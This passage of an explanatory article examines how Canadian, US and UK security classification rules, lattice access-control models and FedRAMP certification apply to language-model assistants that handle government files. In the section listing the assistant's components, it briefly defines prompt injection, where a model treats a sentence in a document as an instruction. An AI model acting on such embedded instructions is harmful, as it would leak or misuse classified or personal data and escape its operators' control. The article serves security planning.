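# Government security classification and large language models: how Canadian, US and UK rules apply to hosting, fine-tuning and retrieval

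## What do classification regimes protect, and what does a language model deployment contain?

In security classification, a government grades information by the harm its disclosure would do and limits each grade to approved people and computers. The rules for doing this make up a classification regime. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom developed their regimes for paper files and later extended them to computers.

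A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Governments want to use such models on their own documents, including classified ones. In the United States, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees government classification. In March, ISOO (2026) announced guidance on using AI with classified information, citing a presidential direction that both requires and encourages agencies to adopt the technology. ISOO names the existing classification order, which dates from 2009, as the source of its authority for the guidance, so for now the older rules apply to the new technology.

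Suppose a defence ministry wants an assistant that answers its staff's plain-language questions using 10,000 personnel files and 500 reports classified Secret. The personnel files contain pay records, postings and medical notes. The reports belong to three groups of staff, here called North, East and West. Members of one group may not read another group's reports, even if they hold the same clearance. A personnel clerk who asks about leave balances should get an answer but learn nothing about the reports. An analyst in North should get North's reports, but not East's reports or a colleague's medical notes.

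### Grading information

A classification regime grades information and authorizes people and systems to handle each grade. These two functions are easy to confuse, especially when a supplier advertises a model as "approved for Secret".

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the US rules for grading information, and it was still the governing order in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official with the power to classify chooses a level based on the damage to national security that could reasonably be expected from unauthorized disclosure. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is neither serious nor exceptionally grave, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must be under government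 control and fall within one of eight subject areas, such as military plans or intelligence sources. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Canada and the UK have different levels but base them on harm in much the same way.

Classification applies to information rather than to the document containing it. Under Obama's order, information keeps its level even if some of the required markings are missing. Readers still rely on the markings to learn the level. A classified document must show its level, who classified it, why, and when the classification ends. It must also show which portions are classified and at what level, so a Secret report may well contain unclassified paragraphs.

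Someone who summarizes a Secret report performs derivative classification, which means marking the new document according to the levels of its sources. This does not require the power to classify information from scratch. The order requires people who do this to attach their name or a personal identifier to the decision, carry the markings forward, and take training at least every two years. If they draw on several sources, they must list them and use the longest classification period among them.

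Items that are individually unclassified may become classified as a compilation if together they reveal an association that none of them reveals alone, and if that association meets the ordinary test of harm. This is usually called aggregation. For example, all the postings of 10,000 people, sorted by date and place, might reveal a deployment, even though one posting in one personnel file reveals little.

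### Authorizing people and systems

Obama's order gives a person access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know, meaning that their task requires the information. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials may also create special access programs, which have stricter admission rules and deliberately few members. These programs are one form of compartment, a subset of information at one classification level that is open only to people on a list or in a named role. The ministry's three groups work in the same way.

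Because computers cannot sign agreements, the order requires agency heads to establish uniform procedures for automated systems that "collect, create, communicate, compute, disseminate, process, or store" classified information. These procedures must prevent access by unauthorized people and preserve the integrity of the information. A language model does most of the things on that list when it answers a single question. Systems are usually approved through an authorization, in which an official formally decides that a system may hold information up to a stated level and accepts the remaining risk. The decision covers a particular set of components, called the authorization boundary.

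Classifying information and authorizing a system are separate decisions. Suppose a clerk copies a North report onto a server that the ministry has authorized only for personnel files. The report is still Secret, and the server is still not authorized for Secret information. This is spillage, the arrival of information on a system that is not authorized to hold it, and somebody now has to find the copies. If the ministry authorizes its assistant for Secret, the assistant may hold Secret reports, but that decision does not determine which analysts may read which reports or how the assistant's output is classified.

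### Labels, and the rules for reading and writing

When people with different clearances share a computer, someone has to turn clearance and need-to-know into checks the computer can run. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* calls a system "multilevel" if it may hold information classified above some users' clearance. The ministry's assistant is multilevel if its personnel clerks have no Secret clearance.

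*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, introduced the standard model, which describes a computer as a collection of subjects and objects. A subject is a running program that acts for a user. An object is a file or anything else that holds information. Every subject and object has a label, such as (Secret, {North}), that pairs a level with a set of need-to-know categories, which correspond to compartments.

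One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every category in the other's set:

(L₁, K₁) ≥ (L₂, K₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

So (Secret, {North, East}) dominates (Secret, {North}). But many pairs have no order. For example, neither (Secret, {North}) nor (Secret, {East}) dominates the other. The same is true of (Top Secret, {}) and (Secret, {North}), so a general who has Top Secret clearance but is not in the North group cannot read North's reports.

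A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, a rule known as "no read up". Bell and LaPadula proved that this rule keeps a system free of improper access if the system starts with none, labels stay fixed, and every new access passes the test. The proof is a short induction over the sequence of requests. They acknowledged that the theorem applies only if the system guarantees that nothing bypasses the check. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a system is useful, since a system that refuses all access satisfies it.

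A rule about reading does not stop leaks through writing. The 1973 report describes a case in which a program with permission to append to a file adds material above the file's level, and a reader with a lower clearance then opens the file. The second volume of the series introduced the remedy, known as "no write down", which lets a program write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the reasoning in the third volume. A program that can read a high file and write to a low one might copy high material into the low file. The low file's recorded level would then be false, and a system that relied on it would have lost control of the situation.

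Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains that this rule applies to programs, not people. An officer with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because the officer is trusted to leave the secrets out. Programs are not trusted in this way. Sandhu's example is a text editor that works as its user expects but also secretly copies a private file for the editor's author. Because nobody can vouch for every program, the model assumes that whatever a program can read may turn up in whatever it can write. Bell allowed exemptions for trusted subjects, but only after a demonstration that the program would not mix material of different levels.

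What remains is the label of a combination. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, showed that under a few mild assumptions the labels form a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a least upper bound: the lowest label that dominates both. For labels of this kind it consists of the higher level and the union of the categories:

(L₁, K₁) ⊕ (L₂, K₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), K₁ ∪ K₂).

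The result's label must be an upper bound of the sources' labels because information from each source must be allowed to flow into the result. It must be the least upper bound because a file that may receive each source separately should also be able to receive the two together. Under the reading and writing rules, a program with label p may carry information from file a to file b only if a ≤ p ≤ b.

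Suppose the ministry labels each personnel file (Unclassified, {Personnel}), since these files hold no national security secrets even though the law protects them. When an analyst in North asks a question, the ministry starts a copy of the assistant at her label, (Secret, {North}). That copy can read North's reports but not East's, because {North} does not contain East. It also cannot read the personnel files, despite their lower level, because it lacks the category Personnel. It can save its answer in North's folder but cannot post it in the unclassified staff newsletter. It may also write into a folder labelled (Secret, {North, East}), even though the analyst cannot open that folder. Sandhu notes that some systems forbid this and allow writing only at the program's own level, since otherwise lower-level programs could damage higher-level files.

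A commander who belongs to both North and East then asks for a comparison of two reports. The answer has the label (Secret, {North, East}), so the North analyst is not allowed to read it, even if most of it came from her own group's report.

If the ministry runs one assistant for everybody, the assistant must be able to read the whole collection, so it needs the label (Secret, {Personnel, North, East, West}). Under "no write down", everything it writes needs a label at least that high, so only people who belong to all three groups and have access to personnel files may read its answers, and there may be no such person. The ministry can instead start a separate copy at each user's label, or it can treat the assistant as a trusted subject and accept the burden of showing that it never mixes information across labels. The number of labels is manageable in either case. Two levels and four categories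 allow 2 × 2⁴ = 32 labels, and real systems use far fewer than they could. Sandhu describes a lattice from military practice in which 21 of 1,024 possible labels were in use.

A Secret program can signal to an unclassified one by using so much memory that the unclassified program's own requests for memory fail. Sandhu calls such routes covert channels and says lattice models cannot control them.

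The lattice model also doesn't account for aggregation. The least upper bound of a label with itself is the same label, so combining two unclassified items always gives an unclassified result, whereas the executive order expressly allows the combination to be classified. For databases, Denning proposed putting names in one class, salaries in another, and the link between a name and a salary under its own control. This works only for pairs that somebody has thought of in advance.

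### What the assistant is made of

To label the assistant's contents, the ministry first needs a list of them. It has seven entries.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. A large model has many billions of them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose and attached to an unchanged model. The input is everything the model receives for one answer: the ministry's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction (prompt injection).

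A vector index stores numerical representations of documents, which software searches by similarity of meaning. Caches hold intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to repeat work. The conversation history is the saved exchange between a user and the assistant. The system also keeps logs for security officers and engineers, which may include full questions and answers.

How the ministry uses the model determines which of these change. It can host the model, which means running it as it is. It can fine-tune it, which means training it further on the ministry's own documents. Or it can use retrieval, where software looks up documents when someone asks a question and adds them to the input.

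| Component | Hosting alone | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed | Change, unless an adapter takes up the change | Fixed |
| Adapters | None needed | New, if the ministry trains one | None needed |
| Input | New with each question | New with each question | New with each question, plus passages from documents |
| Vector index | None | None | New, and changes with the documents |
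| Caches | Fill with results from users' text | As in hosting | Also hold results from document passages |
| Conversation history | Grows with each exchange | Grows, and answers may repeat training text | Grows, and answers draw on documents |
| Logs | Grow with use | Grow, with records of the training run | Grow, with records of which documents came up |

In hosting, the model itself keeps nothing from one question to the next. It can seem to remember earlier messages because the software resends the conversation with each new question. Denning discusses an old concern that a service program might leak one customer's data to another, and reports that the usual remedy is to stop the program from retaining anything after it finishes the customer's work. Fixed weights meet that standard, but the caches, conversation history and logs meet it only if the ministry clears them. A cache shared by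 several groups could also serve as a covert channel, since an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

Fine-tuning is the only one of the three uses that puts the ministry's information into the model. Training passes over the documents and changes the weights slightly each time. An adapter keeps these changes in a separate file that the ministry can detach, but no particular group of numbers in it corresponds to a particular personnel file. The model may later reproduce some of the training text word for word, a problem known as memorization. Fine-tuning also leaves ordinary files, such as the prepared training set and the copies of the weights that engineers save during training.

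Retrieval creates the index and leaves the weights unchanged. Software cuts the 10,500 documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds their text to the model's input. The index usually stores the passages' text as well, so it amounts to a second copy of the collection.

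An index would need a classification label even if it did not contain the text. Bell met the same issue with the file directories of Multics, an early time-sharing system. If a file's name is secret, an unclassified directory that lists the name reveals it, so he concluded that directories need to be classified like any other object.

The labels on the history and the logs depend on what has passed through them. If the commander asks about a North report and then about an East report in one conversation, the saved history contains both and belongs at (Secret, {North, East}). Denning describes systems that raise a file's label automatically as higher material flows in, but she points out that this leaks information, because users with lower clearance can notice that the file has disappeared from their view. The logs contain material from all users, so their label ends up near the top of the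 lattice. Sandhu reproduces a lattice for commercial data processing in which every program may append to the audit trail, only system managers may read it, and its confidentiality is the highest in the system.

These seven components can run on different machines and belong to different organisations. The ministry might run the model on its own servers, buy the index as a service and send its logs to a supplier's monitoring tool. If an authorization covers the model server but not the monitoring tool, Secret text in the logs crosses the authorization boundary.

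### What the rules take for granted

Bell wrote in 1974 that the developers of the model had worked mainly by analogy with the manual procedures for classified documents, with data files in the place of papers in a drawer. He added that the analogy was imperfect, and directories were his example. The regimes still depend on that picture of documents in a drawer, and on five assumptions that go with it:

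1. Information sits in separate items that people can mark and delete.
2. The system decides on access item by item, before it releases anything.
3. Data does not give orders to the system that processes it.
4. A person judges the level of each new document and each new combination.
5. An authorized system stays as it was when the official authorized it.

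## How does Canada apply its Protected and Classified levels to language models?

Canada grades sensitive information on two scales. The Protected scale covers information whose compromise could injure a person, an organization or another interest outside the national interest. The Classified scale covers information whose compromise could injure the national interest, meaning the country's defence and its social, political and economic stability. A ministry's personnel files therefore get a Protected level in Canada, although they would be unclassified under the US classification order.

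Departments manage security under the *Directive on security management* (2019) of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets management rules for the rest of the government. *Levels of security*, a federal guide for contractors, gives a short injury test for each level and the screening that a contractor's employee needs. The last column of this table shows which of the government's three security profiles for commercial clouds reach each level.

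| Level | Injury that compromise could cause | Screening | Cloud profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected A | Injury to an individual, organization or government | Reliability status | Low, Medium, High |
| Protected B | Serious injury to the same | Reliability status | Medium, High |
| Protected C | Extremely grave injury to the same | Enhanced reliability status | None |
| Confidential | Injury to the national interest | Secret clearance | None |
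| Secret | Serious injury to the national interest | Secret clearance | None |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave injury to the national interest | Top Secret clearance | None |

The Protected and Classified levels are separate scales. Disclosing a protected witness's new address could get somebody killed without harming the national interest, so the address might be Protected C and not Classified at all. An employee with a security clearance may also see Protected information, but reliability status alone doesn't give access to Classified information. A personnel clerk with only reliability status could therefore work on personnel files but not open a Secret report.

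AI projects fall under the same rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) refers departments to the security directive. Departments must consult their security and privacy teams before adopting a tool.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Protected and Classified levels measure the harm of disclosure. A computer system can also do harm by being wrong or unavailable, so departments rate it for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Guidance on the security categorization of cloud-based services (ITSP.50.103)* (2020) defines the three terms. Confidentiality means that only authorized people or programs receive the information; integrity means that it is accurate, complete, authentic and intact; and availability means that people can reach and use it in time.

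For each of the three, the Centre, which advises the government on cyber security, distinguishes low, medium and high injury. Low means limited injury at most. Medium means serious injury to an individual or organization, or limited injury to a group. High means extremely grave injury to an individual or organization, or serious injury to a group.

Departments usually state the confidentiality rating as a level, such as Protected B. A system rated "Protected B, medium integrity, medium availability" (PBMM) holds information that could cause serious injury outside the national interest if it leaked, and medium injury if it became corrupted or unavailable. In its guidance on cloud data, the Government of Canada (2022) uses PBMM for general-purpose government systems.

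When a system supports several activities, each of its ratings is the highest that any of those activities has, a rule called the high-water mark. In an example from the Government of Canada's cloud security procedures, one activity is categorized as (Protected A, Medium, Medium) and another as (Protected B, Medium, Low). A service that supports both is categorized as (Protected B, Medium, Medium).

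The integrity rating matters more for a language model than it might for a file server. The Centre's example of an integrity failure is an error or omission in collecting and processing information, and an assistant that misreports someone's leave balance makes such an error. The rating records how much harm the error could do, but not how often the model makes one.

### Where the ministry's files fall

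Disclosing a person's pay and medical notes could seriously injure that person, which is the test for Protected B. A wrong pay record could do comparable harm, while a day without access would mostly be a nuisance. A personnel file therefore seems to fit (Protected B, Medium, Low). The reports are Secret, and if analysts rely on them for current work, (Secret, Medium, Medium) is plausible. An assistant that uses both collections would then be (Secret, Medium, Medium).

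The 10,000 personnel files are harder to place as a collection. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses personnel files as its example of aggregation. Disclosing one file might embarrass somebody, while disclosing a large organization's entire set could be much worse. In the Centre's examples of harm, a privacy violation is low if it affects one person, medium if it affects hundreds, and high if it affects thousands or millions, so the ministry's collection is high by that count.

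Whether high confidentiality amounts to Protected C is a matter of judgement. Both definitions include extremely grave injury to an individual, but the Centre's definition of high also includes serious injury to a group, which the short test for Protected C omits. The sample harms are only a starting point, since the Centre expects each organization to write its own table. Rating harm by the number of people affected would put a single medical file at low, which looks wrong. No cloud profile reaches Protected C, so a ministry that wants a commercial cloud service has a motive to choose Protected B.

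The Centre also warns that personnel records rated medium for privacy may indicate someone's role, and that an adversary could infer an organization's mission or capability from many such roles. For a defence ministry, that would injure the national interest, so the information would move from Protected to Classified. The Department of National Defence (2023) lists risk to the safety of military personnel and civilians on operations among the possible results of compromised information.

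An assistant makes this kind of inference easier. A clerk can ask which engineers moved to a northern base since March and get an answer that would otherwise take a long search through the files. Neither the high-water mark nor the lattice model accounts for such combinations. The Centre instead has a committee adjust the ratings for aggregation and inference, with advice from lead agencies where damage to the national interest may not be obvious. The committee does this beforehand, so it would have to anticipate the questions.

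When an activity's category is unusually high, the Centre says an organization can either build a separate system for it or run everything on one system that meets the higher category. If the ministry puts both collections on one Secret system, clerks will need access to that system just to check leave balances. If it splits the assistant into a Protected B version for clerks and a Secret version for analysts, nobody can ask a question across both collections.

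Neither choice separates North's reports from East's, since both have the same level.

### From the provider's assessment to the department's authorization

Suppose the ministry splits the assistant and wants to run the personnel half on a commercial cloud. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security assesses cloud providers against three baselines:

- Cloud Low covers information up to Protected A where loss of integrity or availability would cause low injury. It applies only to finished software that a provider runs for its customers.
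- Cloud Medium covers information up to Protected B with medium injury from loss of integrity or availability.
- Cloud High also stops at Protected B, but allows for high injury from loss of integrity or availability.

A service that meets Cloud High can support work where errors and outages would be very harmful, but despite what the name may suggest, it may not hold anything more secret than a Cloud Medium service may. The personnel assistant, categorized as (Protected B, Medium, Low), needs Cloud Medium.

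The Centre leads the assessment of services that most departments will share, such as Microsoft 365. The buying department first submits intake forms and nondisclosure agreements. The vendor then pays an independent assessor to test the service and check the evidence. For now, these assessors must hold accreditation from FedRAMP, the US programme for authorizing cloud services. The Centre reviews their findings against Canadian requirements, rates the risks and issues a report that other departments can reuse. When a single department buys software to meet a specific need, it leads the assessment using the Centre's materials, and the Centre verifies the work at checkpoints.

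The Centre's report covers only the security controls the vendor is responsible for, and each department must still carry out its own security assessment and authorization. Under the Government of Canada's procedures, the department puts its own controls in place, assesses whether they work, and presents the results to a senior official, who decides whether to authorize the system. Providers can do much of the other work, but only the government can grant authorization. The department must then monitor the system and keep the authorization current.

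How much the department must build depends on what it buys. With finished software, it manages user accounts and data, and the provider runs the rest. With rented computing power, it also runs the platform and the applications. If the ministry buys a finished assistant, the provider has to write and test the access checks because the search software is part of its application, and the ministry can only configure the access settings that the provider offers. If the ministry rents machines and installs a model itself, it has to write and test those checks, but it can also inspect them.

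The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes its baselines as tailored for "traditional cloud computing" and mentions no AI-specific controls. In its 2020 guidance, it also warned that public cloud providers add services quickly and that outside assessors may not examine a new one until their next cycle. A department should therefore check that an assessment covers the service it wants, such as a new chatbot added to an existing office suite.

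### Protected C and classified information

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's cloud programme doesn't cover Protected C and expressly excludes classified and national security systems. This doesn't prohibit running a language model over Secret reports. The Centre's *Annex 4A* (2015) suggests controls for systems rated Secret with medium integrity and medium availability, the same category as the ministry's reports. But the ministry would have to assess and authorize the system without a reusable report from the cloud programme, using a profile that predates current language models.

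Outside suppliers face further requirements. According to the Government of Canada, a company needs a facility security clearance if its staff work with Secret information, a document safeguarding capability to keep that information on its own premises, and a separate authority for the specific contract to process it electronically. A model supplier that reads customers' prompts to fix faults would have to meet all three requirements before handling any of the ministry's Secret prompts.

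No cloud profile goes as high as Protected C, although it isn't classified. The ministry could put Protected C files on its Secret system, since people with clearances may see Protected information if they need it, but users would then need clearances that the files themselves don't require.

In 2020 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that few public cloud providers could consistently withstand attackers above a grade it calls Td4. That grade includes sophisticated hackers who adapt tools and find unknown weaknesses but avoid risks. A foreign intelligence service that wants a defence ministry's reports may well exceed that grade. For such cases, the Centre advises strengthening the controls, choosing another profile or accepting more risk. Both cloud security and attackers' tools have changed in the six years since that judgement.

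### What staff may put into a chatbot

Under the Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work*, staff may never enter protected, classified or personal information into public tools. "Unclassified" has a narrower meaning in Canadian usage than in American usage. Staff may not put a Protected A file into a public chatbot, even though the file is not classified.

Paid business versions have the same limit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice*, in force since February 2025, restricts the product to unclassified information. Departments that enable it must turn on Microsoft's enterprise data protection and let staff sign in only with government accounts. The Secretariat may audit which institutions have enabled it. The Cyber Centre gives Microsoft 365 as an example of a shared service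 that it assesses, so the assessment of an office suite evidently doesn't determine what information its chatbot may handle.

The government's own chatbot has the same limit. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, built CANChat for public servants. The department's terms, in *Using CANChat*, bar users from entering anything above Unclassified, or any personal, private or sensitive information. A clerk may not even ask about a named colleague's leave, so CANChat does not help the ministry. Users can upload documents, search the web and return to old conversations. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*, reported that February that CANChat had about 11,500 users in 20 departments. Shared Services planned to expand it in phases across the whole government, starting in July 2026.

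Translation is the exception, because departments can use GCtranslate, which translates government texts between English and French. The government's Translation Bureau trained it on data that the Bureau manages, and the Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* describes it as secure up to and including Protected B. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) records that the minister responsible announced the government-wide deployment on 18 June 2026, after a pilot in seven departments and agencies. The *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires departments to make it their default AI translation tool as soon as it reaches them.

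So Canada allows AI services to handle Protected B information, but decides service by service. Shared Services doesn't explain CANChat's lower limit in its terms of use. The limit is probably lower because CANChat passes prompts to several outside companies' models and can send searches to the web, while GCtranslate does one job with a model trained on the government's own data. If so, the ministry can make its strongest case for a Protected B assistant by proposing a narrow tool with one model and no web access.

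These limits depend heavily on users' behaviour. If a clerk uploads a personnel file to CANChat anyway, that is spillage, and the saved conversation may hold a copy. Stephen Burt, then the federal chief data officer, told The Logic in June 2025 that many public servants were already using ChatGPT and similar tools for work. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reported that the Translation Bureau rushed to build its tool after learning that staff were using free services on potentially sensitive material. A ban seems to work poorly when the approved alternative is worse or doesn't exist. Burt acknowledged that staff would switch to CANChat only if it was as good as commercial products.

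The Secretariat is still adding to its rules. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* now lists guidance on working with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

### Data residency and foreign law

Data residency is the requirement that information stay in a particular country. Public clouds don't ensure this automatically. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that customers usually can't see where their data is unless the provider offers location restrictions and the customer sets them. For an assistant, these restrictions would have to cover prompts, logs and caches as well as stored documents. *Booth 30*, an undated Shared Services Canada exhibit, told staff that chatbots like ChatGPT and Copilot store information abroad and fail federal privacy and security requirements. However, the Secretariat's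 notice permits Copilot for Work, with its required settings, for unclassified text.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Canada. Encrypting stored files helps if only the Canadian government holds the keys. Encryption helps less with a language model, because the model has to work on readable text and whoever operates its servers may be able to capture the prompts.

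The government's answer is sovereignty, by which it means Canadian control of data, technology and services. Joshua Turner, who manages data science and AI at Shared Services Canada, said in a video on the department's *CANChat* page that the aim was a tool "subject to Canadian law and only Canadian law". The department says it built CANChat and operates it entirely in Canada.

That is a strong claim given the models CANChat offers. In February, Hemmadi found that users could choose Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, or Command A from the Toronto company Cohere. Anyone can download Llama's weights and run them on their own servers without sending prompts to Meta. Gemini and GPT-5 normally run on servers operated by their makers or their makers' cloud partners. If CANChat uses them this way, an American company handles the prompts, and American law can reach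 them wherever the servers are. The possible harm is small because CANChat is limited to unclassified, non-personal text, but the same arrangement would be a serious problem for Protected B information.

It can also be hard to tell from official descriptions who owns a company. Collins (2026), in *Disguise Canadian?*, reported that the government had described three companies working on a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although all three have their headquarters abroad. An Ottawa office doesn't determine which country's courts can give a company orders.

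The government's plan for a domestic alternative centres on Cohere. The company's first publicly disclosed federal contract was a one-year licence from November 2025, worth $339,000 (Canadian), for a single copy of Command A on government-approved computers in Canada. On 29 October 2026 the government committed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, in stages, alongside Nvidia, Bell and others. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, called the stake a big step toward digital sovereignty, but none of the published conditions concerns Protected or Classified information.

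In June, Bell, Cohere and two other Canadian companies agreed to build AI infrastructure in Canada, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026). The Government of Canada's *GC AI Platform* offers departments Canadian data centres and cloud services, with approved models that they can customize. The 2026 budget adds $1 billion for AI in departments and services, according to Pringle's *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (2026). A new organization, Digital Transformation Canada, is to absorb Shared Services, according to Governance Matters' *Implementing AI in Government* (2026).

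For the ministry's Secret reports, the model's size may matter more than any of these sums. Cohere says Command A runs on two Nvidia chips, which would let the ministry keep the whole assistant on its own hardware, away from public clouds and foreign operators. The ministry would still have to authorize that system itself. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, also has a contract with Cohere. It has declined to disclose what the work covers, citing national security, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Cohere model already handles classified information.

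## What does a FedRAMP authorization of a language model cover?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial cloud services for US federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the program, which dates from 2011. Canada also relies on FedRAMP's accredited assessors. Most suppliers offer their leading language models as cloud services, so they generally have to go through FedRAMP to sell these models to agencies.

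FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. Its levels are separate from the classification scale, so even the highest FedRAMP authorization does not by itself allow a service to hold a Secret report. Much unclassified information is still sensitive. In the United States, unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to protect is called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The ministry's personnel files would be CUI there.

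### Impact levels and certification classes

FedRAMP took its levels from FIPS 199, a federal standard for rating computer systems. An agency separately rates how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm its operations, its assets or individuals. The rating is Low if the harm would be limited, Moderate if serious, and High if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system, whereas Canada keeps the three separate.

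Suppose an agency runs a public website for flood warnings. Nothing on it is secret, so confidentiality is Low. A false warning could do serious harm, so integrity is Moderate. An outage during a flood could cost lives, so availability is High. The system as a whole is High, even though all its content is public.

FedRAMP used the same three names for the services it assessed until 4 May, when it replaced them with certification classes (FedRAMP, 2026). Class B corresponds to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High. Class A is a new entry level, and a Class A provider has 12 months from its first federal customer to start moving to a higher class (FedRAMP, 2026). According to MAD Security's *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years*, the old names will stay in parentheses after the new ones until the end of 2026.

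FedRAMP also now calls its approvals certifications instead of authorizations. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people had mistaken a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket, government-wide acceptance of risk. A certification means that a service has completed FedRAMP's assessment. As in Canada, each agency must still rate and authorize its own system.

The class also does not rate a service's security. An earlier version of the scheme used numbered levels, and FedRAMP warned that these "only indicate the coverage and depth of the assessment materials" that agencies can consult.

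### From written controls to security indicators

The older route to certification is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls. Traditionally, a provider first had to find an agency to sponsor it, then describe in writing how it met each control for its level. FedRAMP's 2023 lists contain 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. An independent assessor checked the descriptions, and the sponsor and FedRAMP reviewed the result. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) called this process time-consuming, expensive and one of the biggest obstacles to federal use of AI.

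GSA announced the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. A provider can apply without a sponsor, and Key Security Indicators replace most of the written descriptions. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 of them in 12 themes. Each indicator states an outcome, and the provider shows that its service achieves it, using automated checks where possible. Under Rev5, for example, a provider might write that only approved engineers can open a customer database. Under 20x, a program might query the live system every day and report any other account with access.

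Some outcomes are hard to automate. For example, one entry in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to keep reviewing whether its security training is effective for employees in general and for those in high-risk roles. The entry also lists related older controls, so 20x reorganizes much of the old catalogue and changes the kind of evidence a provider submits.

Certified providers must also produce quarterly reports listing changes, accepted vulnerabilities and security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

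### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together the heads of IT at federal agencies, asked FedRAMP to move chatbots up the queue. FedRAMP (2025) put its criteria into effect on 18 August. They apply to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and a service has to meet all five:

- It offers the tools that large organizations need to manage users: single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access according to a user's role, and real-time analytics.
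- It guarantees that customers' data stays separate and protected, including anything a model learns from training on that data.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the CIO Council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose terms GSA has already negotiated.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of FedRAMP accepting it for priority.

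Only the second criterion addresses a problem specific to trained models. It bars "model information from training on customer data" from leaving the customer's environment unless the customer authorizes it. FedRAMP thus recognized that a model can retain some of its training data. If a provider trained an adapter on a ministry's personnel files, it would need the ministry's agreement to merge that adapter into the model it sells to other customers.

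The condition still allows training on customer data, and it does not define "model information". The term presumably covers changed weights and adapters, but it is less clear whether it covers, for example, statistics on which answers users preferred. The criteria also do not specify who may consent on an agency's behalf, or whether a contract clause counts as consent.

The condition also does not protect data inside the customer's environment. An adapter that had memorized medical notes might output them to any clerk allowed to use it, without anything leaving the ministry. Failing the condition does not by itself prevent a provider from applying in the ordinary way, because it is a condition only for priority.

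An agency can ask for more in its contract. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that GSA issued a long-awaited clause for AI purchases around the start of October, and that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organizations, was the first service on the priority list. FedRAMP's entry for it records that OpenAI guarantees data separation but does not describe a test of this. OpenAI planned to finish certification at the Low level by early November 2025. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, a government shutdown then stopped FedRAMP from meeting providers for six weeks. ChatGPT Enterprise was certified on 9 January 2026.

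### What OpenAI's certification includes

OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had reached the Moderate level under 20x. The API Platform lets an agency's software send text to OpenAI's models and receive replies. FedRAMP lists the offering as Class C (Moderate) in its public register, the Marketplace, and labels it a 20x pilot because OpenAI earned the certification before the full 2026 rules took effect.

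The certified offering is separate from OpenAI's commercial products and has fewer features. This table follows the November version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

| Product | Available in the certified offering | Unavailable or not listed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on the web | Chat mode, with search of web pages that OpenAI has stored | Other modes; live web search |
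| API Platform | Main GPT models; conversations; file uploads | Image, speech, transcription, real-time and life-science models; fine-tuning |
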